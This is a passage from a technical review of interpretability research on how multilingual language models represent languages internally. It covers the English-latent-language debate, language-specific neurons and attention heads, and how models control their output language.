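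How much a model shares representations across languages also depends on its training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much more English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts than one would expect anyway. This excess overlap was close to zero in GPT-2, an older model trained almost entirely on English, and higher in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. A model therefore has to learn a shared representation of English and Chinese, since its architecture alone does not provide one.

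The result closest to a value judgment concerns toxicity. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, includes evidence that some of the features that identify toxic text are the same in different languages, especially in the middle layers. Features found in English also helped to detect toxic text in other languages. But the overlap was uneven and depended on how closely related the languages were. Recognising an insult is also simpler than deciding whether someone has acted wrongly, because insults often contain recognisable words.

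## Whether the shared representations are English

Representations that many languages share could be neutral between those languages, or they could in effect be English. The difference affects how to explain values that change with the prompt language. If a model translated a Chinese story into English internally and judged the English version, its middle layers should produce much the same judgment as when the story is given in English. A different judgment in Chinese would then have to come from something lost in the internal translation or from the last layers.

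The idea that multilingual models work in English was popular before anyone had tested it. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news article saying that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Most later work on the question grew out of their study.

### From "fleur" to 花

Wendler and colleagues tested the three sizes of Llama-2 on three kinds of task. In the translation task, the model sees four words with their translations and translates a fifth. In the repetition task, it copies a word in the same language. In the cloze task, it fills in a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for something people use to play soccer and basketball. Each prompt has one obvious answer, so the researchers could look it up in several languages and follow its probability through the layers with the logit lens.

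A word can begin with several different tokens. If $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of tokens that can begin the right word in language $\ell$, the score for that language is

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t)$$

For "flower", the set contains the whole word and shorter pieces such as "flow" and "fl", with or without a space in front. For 花, it contains the character's token and the first byte of its encoding. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because much of the probability may fall on tokens that don't begin any of the right words.

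The "fleur" prompt is a translation task of this kind. Its four examples pair "vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪 and "montagne" with 山, so it contains no English. The lens shows nothing sensible at first, then "flower", and finally 花. Because the whole English word appears, this example doesn't depend on the pieces "f" and "fl", which could also begin the French "fleur".

The order was the same on average. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens spread its probability over nearly the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. The entropy, a measure of how spread out the probability is, was about 14 bits, out of a maximum of about 15 for this vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, the entropy was only 1 or 2 bits, and the English word dominated. The Chinese word became dominant in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues found a similar pattern for French, German and Russian, and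 in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer.

The exception was the repetition task in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English one. The researchers suspect tokenization is responsible. They had chosen Chinese words that each fit in one token, while most of the Russian words needed several, and the model seemed to rely less on English when it had a single token for the word.

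It would be easy to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and back. Wendler and colleagues don't, because the lens uses so little of the state. They measured this with what they call token energy. If $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$ and $v$ is the size of the vocabulary, the energy of a state $h$ is given by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

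This measure compares how closely the state lines up with the output vectors to how closely those vectors line up with one another. A state that resembled a typical output vector would score around 100 percent. In the largest model, the score stayed near 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to about 30 percent just as Chinese replaced English. So during the English phase, most of the state points in directions that have little to do with the next word in any language.

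They therefore interpret the middle layers as working with concepts that lie closest to English words. They attribute this closeness to English to the amount of English in the training text, and describe English as a semantic pivot rather than a purely lexical one.

The softmax makes such a lean look larger than it is. The ratio between the two probabilities depends exponentially on the difference between the scores:

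$$\frac{P(\text{flower})}{P(\text{花})} = e^{\,z_{\text{flower}} - z_{\text{花}}}$$

A lead of 3 in the score makes "flower" 20 times as probable as 花, and a lead of 5 makes it almost 150 times as probable. The lens can therefore give an almost entirely English reading even when the state is only somewhat closer to the English word. The English word comes out first whether the middle layers hold English words, which is the simpler account, or concepts that lean towards English, so the lens can't distinguish between the two.

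### Whole sentences and steering

Schut and colleagues argue that English plays a larger part. They used bigger models and had each write 720 sentences from open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the lens readings of the intermediate layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in these readings before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalents appeared for the grammatical words "du" and "le".

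Nouns and verbs often went through English, while prepositions and articles rarely did, at least in Llama and Aya. The share of words that went through English varied a lot between models. For Mandarin, it was 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B. Gemma had the least multilingual training of the four and Aya the most, which fits the idea that the use of English comes from the training data. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because French and German are major training languages for both Mixtral and Llama, and the two models still differ.

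The method counts only English words, not the Spanish or German equivalents that may also have appeared, so it can't distinguish a state that is English from one close to the words of several languages. Some words are also spelled the same in two languages, like "water" in English and Dutch. Schut and colleagues mark these separately because they can't tell which language the word belongs to.

Schut and colleagues' steering experiment is more interesting because it changes what the model writes. They computed a steering vector for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language, and added it while the model was writing in the same language or another one. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors from English generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that in a universal space, vectors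 from every language should work about equally well.

The better performance of English steering vectors doesn't quite show that the shared representations are English. An English vector can only steer Dutch text if the two languages share something, so the success of English vectors is evidence of sharing. They may work better because the shared direction is easier to estimate from English sentences. The models have seen far more English, and the test words are split into fewer tokens in English. In Llama, they take 1.4 tokens on average in English and 2.1 in Dutch. A vector from Dutch sentences could therefore be a noisier estimate of the same direction. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same topic are fairly similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, and that part of the remaining difference comes from the language of the sentences.

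They also mixed the internal states for one fact in two languages. If these states split into a content part and a language part, as in the averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues, a mixture of the English and Dutch states for "the capital of Canada", with weight $\alpha$ on the Dutch one, is

$$h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

and the fact should survive at any weight. It mostly did: the accuracy of the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages. The models tended to answer in English, which the researchers take as further evidence of an English-centred space. But it could also mean only that English is the language a model falls back on when the signals about the output language conflict.

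Schut and colleagues offer two explanations for their disagreement with Wendler's group. A model may encode a concept in a form that all languages share but use a form closer to English when it generates text. Or the disagreement may come from the tasks, since choosing one correct word is different from writing an open-ended sentence.

The disagreement continues in more recent work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that reasoning models' internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match those for English, which they take to suggest an English-centred pathway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, argue that models have a core that belongs to no language. They point out that recent models do better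 in other languages than in English on some tasks, which would be surprising if models had to represent every problem in English first. Similar development across languages is expected under either view, so Liu's result does little to decide between them.

### Models trained on more Japanese

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, then a model with more Japanese in its training should show Japanese there. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this on three models of the same size, with 13 billion parameters each:

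- Llama-2, with about 90 percent English and 0.1 percent Japanese;
- Swallow, which is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese;
- LLM-jp, which learned from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

Japanese words often take more than one token, so the researchers scored whole words. At each layer, they took the lens probability of the first token, supplied that token as input, took the probability of the next one and multiplied the results:

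$$P_j(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_j(x_k \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

Here $j$ is the layer and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the tokens of the word. They chose 166 words whose Chinese and Japanese forms differ.

On Japanese tasks, Llama-2's middle layers again showed English, while Swallow's showed both English and Japanese. LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese, with almost no English when the task involved only Japanese. Swallow and LLM-jp also showed Japanese on tasks that didn't involve the language. When translating the French "préparation" into the Chinese 准备, Llama-2 showed the beginning of an English word, LLM-jp showed the Japanese 準備, and Swallow showed both.

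The latent language in LLM-jp depended on the task. Japanese was stronger than English when the output was Chinese, and English was stronger when the output was French. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English, so its training mix alone can't explain the switch. The switch fits better with the idea that the middle layers hold a concept and the lens shows whichever familiar words are nearest to it on the way to the output.

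Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to models for Chinese, French and Arabic. Most models that began as English models and were then trained further in another language still relied mainly on English, but also used the new language. Models trained on a more balanced mix of languages from the start relied mainly on their specialised language. When translating, these balanced models often showed what the researchers call a "Probabilistic Cascade", in which a latent language similar to the source language peaks first, then one similar to the target language, and then the target language itself.

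The Japanese and Chinese results are the most reliable. Some of the English test words are also French words, which probably explains why the French model Lucie-7B sometimes appeared to favour English. The researchers relied on GPT-4 for the Arabic translations and had limited means of checking them. They also used these models to study cultural questions, where the latent language might affect an answer's content as well as its wording.

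A small experiment on Swallow suggests that, for simple nouns, the late layers change the latent language into the output language and leave the meaning mostly alone. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms, Zhong and colleagues computed the average difference between the states at layer 26, where the top words were usually English, and layer 40, the last layer. Adding this vector to a state at layer 26 changed the top words from English to Japanese words with the same meaning. Only a few of the vector's 5,120 dimensions showed large changes.

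*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to newer models at the first word of their written reasoning. In CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, the readings were mostly Japanese from the early layers on. Qwen-3 and a Swallow model showed many Chinese tokens. These results suggest that "models think in English" describes one generation of mostly English models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* likewise finds that the mix of training languages shapes the internal representations.

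### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku offers a way to reconcile these results. They conclude that the model's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, but that English has a privileged connection to the output. When the model is asked for the opposite of "small", the shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model depends more on extra features that each promote a particular meaning in a particular language.

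English output also seems to need less active promotion than output in other languages. The features for an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that produce "large". They work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing other features that would suppress "large" in English and promote its equivalent in languages such as French. The model therefore produces English unless something switches it to another language, and the English context mostly prevents that switch. Lindsey and colleagues call English the default output of a multilingual representation.

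This would also explain the logit lens results. The lens skips the remaining layers, so it measures only the direct connection between a state and the output words. A feature could respond equally to English, French and Chinese text and still be decoded as "large", because its strongest direct connection is to the English word and the features that would turn it into "grand" act later. We would expect to see the English phase in Llama-2 if it worked like Claude, but whether it does is less certain, because Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in one model and mainly for one pair of words.

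Intervention experiments on other models also suggest that English is the default. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that two models were much easier to steer towards English than away from it. When the researchers removed the vector for the language in use, such as Spanish or Chinese, the model reverted to English. They suggest that the late layers must actively suppress English to keep writing in another language. Their Llama model also kept refusing a harmful request when they steered its Spanish refusal into English, so in this case at least, changing the language did not change the decision to refuse.

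In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments on Gemma-3-4B, the switch to English came one layer before content began to transfer. Even a vector from the wrong sentence could produce this switch. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain in similarity to the correct English translation jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points. The choice between non-English languages was settled only around layer 24.

If the model first put the content into English words, the English signal and the content should appear together. A signal that appears earlier, without the content, looks more like a setting for the output language. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the patching shows that a request for English takes effect early, not that every prompt passes through an English state.

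*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched single attention heads in Aya-Expanse and Llama and found that English affected other languages less than expected, and was also less affected by them. It speculates that the models represent meaning more neutrally in English. This seems at odds with how easily *Steering the Language Axis* moved models towards English, but both could be right, because the first study changed attention heads and the second changed a direction in the whole state.

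### Three probes on the same states

Most claims about latent languages depend on the logit lens, and until recently few people had checked whether other methods agree with it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three probes to the same internal states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models range from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, a recent and much more multilingual model, and most have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

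Each probe takes a state $h$ and estimates a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language $\ell$. Two of them decode the state into words. For these, the researchers generated a short continuation from an intermediate layer, using either the logit lens or the tuned lens, and had a separate program identify its language. The third probe doesn't look at words at all. It is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes where the states for each language usually lie. At every layer, the researchers collected states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a mean $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$ for each. The estimate for a new state is then

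$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{k} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the fitted bell curve at $h$. A state scores high for Turkish if it lies where states from Turkish text tend to lie.

Bayazit and colleagues first ran a test like Wendler's, where each correct answer is a single word. When Llama-2 translated between two languages other than English, it often gave the English word a fairly high probability. Aya-23-8B did this less, and Apertus-8B less still. In Apertus, the probability of the target-language word also rose earlier. So by Wendler's measure, the English phase shrinks as models become more multilingual.

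They then turned to ordinary exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, where no list of correct words restricts the result. The three probes gave different pictures of the later half of the models:

| Probe | What counts as evidence for a language | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The language of the text decoded from the state | Much more English than the other two |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a learned adjustment at each layer | Mainly the language of the question |
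| Gaussian mixture | Which language's usual region the state lies in | Mainly the language of the question, with much less English than the logit lens |

The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Between half and three quarters of the way through that model, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the Gaussian probe already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both methods gave English little weight, but they often picked different top languages. Bayazit and colleagues measured how often the two methods' top languages matched across training checkpoints of Apertus and OLMo-2. Agreement was low throughout, and especially low for Apertus.

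The probe and lens results also changed at different layers. In Llama-2 and Aya, the Gaussian probe's language predictions became uncertain near the start of the network and confident again from the middle layers on, while the lens readings generally changed much later. The patterns also varied by model. States in Aya moved towards the English region for a few layers and then away again. States in Apertus hardly ever did, though they sometimes landed in the region of a third language. In OLMo-2, an English-centred model, the languages stayed separate in nearly every layer, but text decoded from the model leaned towards English.

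The subject of the questions made little difference to the amount of English. The researchers had expected instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, to increase it because the tuning data is often less multilingual, but they found little sign of this.

The OLMo-2 result shows why the two probes can disagree and both be right. A state from a French question still carries a marker of French, as Martins and Dunn found for the middle of a small Llama model. The Gaussian probe is built to find such a marker, while the logit lens finds which word the model would produce if it stopped at that state. The same state can therefore lie among other French states and still be closest to an English word.

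Both the tuned lens and the Gaussian probe can distort the results. Bayazit and colleagues think the tuned lens may have partly erased the signs of English, as Wendler's group had feared. The Gaussian probe has to divide all its probability among the candidate languages, so it can't classify a state as belonging to none of them. When it assigns an Apertus state to a third language, the state may be far from every language's usual region. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that such methods can also fail because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's states to crowd into a few directions. Its Gaussian probe fully models how the dimensions vary together, whereas Bayazit's group treats them as independent, so the "Gaussian mixture" results in the two studies may not measure quite the same thing.

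### Which claims survive

The disagreement undermines any claim about a model's latent language that rests on a single probe. The 41 percent for Aya is the share of words for which the logit lens showed an English equivalent, and it doesn't measure how much of Aya's processing happens in English. The same limit applies to the mix of Japanese and English found in Swallow, and to the proposal by Zhao and colleagues that models solve tasks in English, which is based on counts of decoded English tokens.

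Comparisons made with a single probe are more reliable. The logit lens shows less English in more multilingual models and more Japanese in models trained on more Japanese text, and a fixed bias in the lens would not produce those differences. But Bayazit and colleagues warn that how multilingual a model is doesn't fully predict which languages the lens shows.

The study included no intervention experiments, so it does little to weaken the evidence from them. Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's representation over several languages and found that the model could still translate the concept. Their conclusion did not depend on assigning a language to that representation. The same is true of the steering results and of the tests in which models revert to English. Together, these results are good evidence that the middle layers share concepts between languages and that models turn those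 concepts into English more easily than into other languages. They don't show that the model first translates a French question into English.

A strict version of that claim is that a French question leads to the same middle-layer state as its English translation. The Gaussian probe results give this little support, since most of the states examined stayed outside the English region. A weaker version, which could still be true, is that the state keeps its French marker but represents the content in a form shaped by English. To test this, researchers could remove the English-leaning part of the middle-layer state while a model works on a French problem, and check whether this does more damage than removing a Dutch-leaning part of the same size. They would have to measure damage by the quality of the reasoning, because the output language would probably change anyway.

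Wendler et al. and Schut et al. both worry that an English-leaning concept space could carry Anglocentric or Western attitudes into other languages. Their experiments don't test this, and an English word in the middle layers would be poor evidence for it. Suppose the logit lens showed "family" and "loyalty" while a model read the paternity-test story in Chinese. The words would be English, but the emphasis on loyalty would fit the verdict the model gives in Chinese. To find out which verdict the middle layers encode, one would have to compare how strongly they support each side when the model reads the same story in English and in Chinese.

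## The parts of a model that handle particular languages

Although the middle layers share much of their content between languages, a model still has to recognise the language it is reading and write in the right one. Researchers have traced this work to small groups of neurons and attention heads, and to certain layers. Their location matters for the question about values because, if information about the language entered only in the last layers, a verdict formed earlier couldn't depend on it.

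### Finding language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a measure that many later studies use. They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama-2, about 100 million tokens per language, and recorded when each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. If a neuron is active on a share $p_k$ of the tokens in language $k$, they rescale these shares to add up to 1 and calculate the entropy:

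$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

A low entropy means that the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. Four invented neurons and three languages show how this works:

| Neuron | English | Chinese | Japanese | Shares after rescaling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | 0.86 |
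| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 |

Neuron A's entropy is about 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.39. Neuron C is equally active in all three languages, so its entropy is the maximum, $\ln 3$. Neuron D has the same entropy as A but is rarely active, so Tang and colleagues would discard it. They require a neuron to be active on more than a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, and this minimum was 51.5 percent in the largest Llama-2 model. They then keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

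A neuron like B can still be classified as language-specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages count as specific if their score is low enough. In Llama-2, about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share.

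The 1 percent rule also means that the method labels some neurons language-specific in any model, whether or not they are special. The largest Llama-2 has 2.29 million neurons, so the total of about 23,000 language-specific ones follows from the rule. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. The informative results are the neurons' locations and the effects of disabling them.

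In the largest Llama-2 model, most language-specific neurons are in layers near the input and output. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Across the whole model, only 836 neurons are specific to English, compared with about 5,000 or 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training text.

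BLOOM, a model with a more balanced mix of training languages, doesn't fit this pattern. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the first ten layers have at most 10 language-specific neurons between them, while the last layer has up to 1,837.

### Switching the neurons off

To test whether the neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set their activations to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons in the largest Llama-2 lowered its score in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, and switching off its French neurons lowered its score in French from 4.19 to 2.50. Switching off random neurons made little difference.

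The damage also spread to other languages. Removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as much as removing the Spanish neurons did, and removing the Indonesian neurons lowered the French score by more than a point. The damage spread less when the researchers measured how well the model predicted ordinary text.

In one example, the model had to write as a climber on the summit of Everest. Without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, it mixed Traditional characters with English phrases, but it still described the climb and the climber's excitement. This suggests that the neurons affect the wording more than the content, though it is a single case.

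Zhao and colleagues select neurons by their effect instead of their activity. If $T(h)$ is the output of a layer and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is its output with neuron $N$ set to zero, the importance of the neuron for a document $c$ is

$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert$$

A neuron belongs to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every sample document in that language. The method covers the attention parameters as well as the MLP. Switching off about 0.13 percent of the neurons in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama-2, reduced its average score for summarising news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect.

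Zhao and colleagues then removed the neurons from one group of layers at a time and tested reading comprehension. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Layers affected | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ("understanding") | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle ("task-solving") | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
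| Late ("generation") | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

The early-layer results fit the idea that neurons there convert other languages into a common form, a step English hardly needs. The middle-layer results are harder to explain, because removing supposedly language-specific neurons hurt English too. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on English to solve the task. But their criterion selects neurons that are important in one language without checking that they are unimportant in others, so in the middle layers it may have picked out neurons that all the languages use.

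A training experiment also suggests that languages share processing. When the researchers fine-tuned only the neurons for Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, on 400 documents in that language, the average English score also rose, by 3.5 points.

The results for the late layers are also puzzling. Removing the neurons there lowered scores in the other languages by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, even in summarisation, where the model has to write whole sentences. The collapse under full removal therefore can't come from the late layers alone.

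### Language or script

A neuron that is active on Hindi may be responding to the language or only to its script. To separate the two, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages with the same sentences written in Latin letters. It applies Tang's measure to both versions, in Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters.

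Typically, fewer than 30% of the language-specific neurons found for either version were shared by both, and the overlap between the converted text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the set much less, and the overlap was often above 70% for languages with distinctive scripts. So the neurons seem to respond mainly to characters and common word pieces, and not to grammar.

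The separation also lasted beyond the first layers. In a 16-layer Llama model, the overlap between the two versions of a language peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9. The separation persisted in the larger models, which handle romanised text better.

This result is consistent with the evidence for shared concepts, because the comparison covers only neurons selected for being language-specific. Verma and colleagues found that the model's output depended most on units that stay the same when the surface form of the text changes. The comparison also used text romanised by a program, which may differ from the romanised Hindi that people type. Still, the result complicates the term "language-specific". If a model answers a moral question differently in Hindi, asking again in romanised Hindi would help show whether the difference depends on the language or the script.

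### Neurons that move states into and out of the shared space

Switching off neurons shows that the model needs them, but not what they do. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that some neurons move the model's internal state between a region specific to one language and a region that languages share. They tested this on Llama-3-8B and two other models, in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

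If neuron $i$ has activation $\alpha_i$ and output vector $v_i$, its MLP adds $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ to the residual stream. One can therefore ask whether a single term in this sum moves the state closer to a target region. Let $h_k$ be the state just before the MLP for sentence $k$, and $C$ the centre of the target region. The score of a neuron is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\cos(h_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\; C) - \cos(h_k,\; C)\right]$$

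A positive score means the neuron, on average, turns the state towards the target. Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that lead into the shared space, setting $C$ to the average state of English sentences and their translations. They searched layers 21 to 32 for neurons that lead out of it, setting $C$ to the average state for the language in question.

They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring inward neurons for each language, about 0.2 percent of the total. Normally, the middle-layer states of an English sentence and its translation are much more alike than those of two unrelated sentences. Without the inward neurons, most of this gap in similarity disappeared. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

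The loss also affected the model's answers. On short factual questions that Llama-3-8B had originally answered fairly well, the scores changed as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

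Tezuka and Inoue conclude that these neurons are essential for reasoning. Their results support this for Dutch and Italian but only weakly for Korean. The hypothesis suggests the opposite order, because Japanese and Korean start furthest from English and so should depend most on neurons that carry them into an English-like space. Without the neurons, answers worsened most in Dutch and Italian, even though sentences in these languages stayed fairly close to their English translations. The inward neurons for Dutch and Italian may therefore have other functions too.

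Most inward neurons are not language-specific, since their activity hardly depends on whether the input is in the language in question. Outward neurons are more specific, especially the strongest ones, and are mostly in the final layer. This makes sense if the states of all languages converge on the same region in the middle of the model and then diverge. But the states of Japanese and Korean sentences never fully merged with those of the European languages, even in the middle layers.

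The method is limited by its assumption that the shared region lies around English. It also covers only the MLP, so it can't detect transfers that happen through attention.

### Attention heads for meaning and for target language

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied attention using activation patching on whole sentences. They gave models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families five example translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. They then corrupted the examples in one of two ways. Using a mixture of languages for the translations removed the information about the target language. Replacing the translations with random sentences in the target language kept that information but removed the link in meaning between the paired sentences.

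For each attention head, the researchers copied its average output on the intact prompts into the run on a spoiled prompt, and measured how much more probable the correct next word became:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{correct word} \mid \text{spoiled, head restored}) - \log P(\text{correct word} \mid \text{spoiled})$$

A head with a large $\Delta$ on the mixed-language prompts is a language head, and one with a large $\Delta$ on the random-sentence prompts is a translation head. Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1 percent of the total, stood out, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The two groups were mostly separate. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the overlap between the top 5 percent of each was 0.13, where 1 would mean identical sets.

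Adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of each group made the 12-billion-parameter Gemma translate a sentence without instructions, about as well as it did when asked to. Adding outputs from only one group was not enough.

When the model translated from English, removing 1 percent of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence instead of keeping to the target language. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English, but removing the translation heads ruined the quality. This agrees with the evidence from Claude that English is the default output. The model needs the language heads to write in any other language.

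A vector from the translation heads for one pair of languages could also replace the vector for another pair with little loss, except in pairs involving Wolof, a West African language that the models handle poorly. This is further evidence of shared content, and it comes from whole sentences, not only single nouns.

The signal that language heads carry for a language lies close to the names of places where people speak it. When Lasnier and colleagues projected a language head's output onto the vocabulary of a smaller Gemma model, the top words for French included "Quebec" as well as "French". For Swahili they included "Tanzania", "African" and "Kenya", and for Portuguese "Brazil". The projection doesn't show that the model uses these associations, but it suggests one way a choice of language could also introduce a setting.

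### Controlling the output language

Researchers can change the output language without much effect on the quality of the answers. Llama-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. When Tang and colleagues raised the activity of the neurons for the question's language to its usual level, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent, and the quality rating barely changed.

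Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, studied which layers control the language a model replies in. Qwen-3-32B often solved a task but replied in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the exam question was in another language, its accuracy was 60.5 percent, but only 8 percent of its replies were in the intended language.

English dominated the logit-lens readings until about layer 55 of the model's 64, a relative depth of 0.86. After that, the intended language overtook English, and the states for different languages began to move apart.

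They then trained only the last two layers, on about 2,000 exam questions from business subjects. On other subjects, the share of replies in the intended language rose from 8 to 99.6 percent. Training the whole model did no better. Training a random selection of layers instead reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Tamo and colleagues conclude that these late layers control the language and do not affect the reasoning. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so because accuracy also changed. Training only the last two layers raised accuracy on math problems posed entirely in one language from 66.6 to 86.8 percent. Some of this gain probably comes from the worked solutions in the training examples, which taught the model to write out its reasoning in a useful form. Still, changing only these layers had a large effect on which answers the model reached.

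A further question is whether pushing a model towards one language also pushes it towards others. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models. For each pair, they took words and their translations and averaged the differences between the output vectors, which gave a direction such as "English to French". They then compared the directions $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ for two pairs with an adjusted inner product:

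$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the output vectors for the whole vocabulary vary together. Dividing it out prevents general correlations in the vocabulary from making unrelated directions look alike. A result near zero means moving along one direction does not affect the other.

When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually close to independent in this sense. The exceptions mainly involved similar languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text. Adding a direction changed the probabilities of individual words but gave only limited control over whole replies. The analysis also leaves out the middle layers, where the languages may be more entangled.

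### Language information from the first layers on

Martins and Dunn found a marker of the language in the middle layers of a small Llama model. Other results show that this information is already present in the early layers. In Llama-2, language-specific neurons are most concentrated in the second layer. Tezuka and Inoue found that sentences in distant languages occupy separate regions from the early layers on. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the features for the text's language in the first few layers was enough to change the language of the answer.

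BLOOM is an exception. It has almost no language-specific neurons in its early layers, but Tamo and colleagues found that the lens readings there already favour the language of the prompt, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The two results are compatible because a Hindi token has a different embedding from an English one, so the residual stream contains information about the language before any neuron has added to it. The number of language-specific neurons in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much information about the language is available there.

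Some components use information about the language well before the model's last layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that the two strongest language heads for translation from English to French were in layers 17 and 24 of a 34-layer Gemma model. These heads help to choose the output language, which shows that a component in the middle of the model can use information about languages. A component that contributes to a moral judgment could do the same, but these heads don't show that a judgment depends on the language.

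### Right answers lost in the conversion

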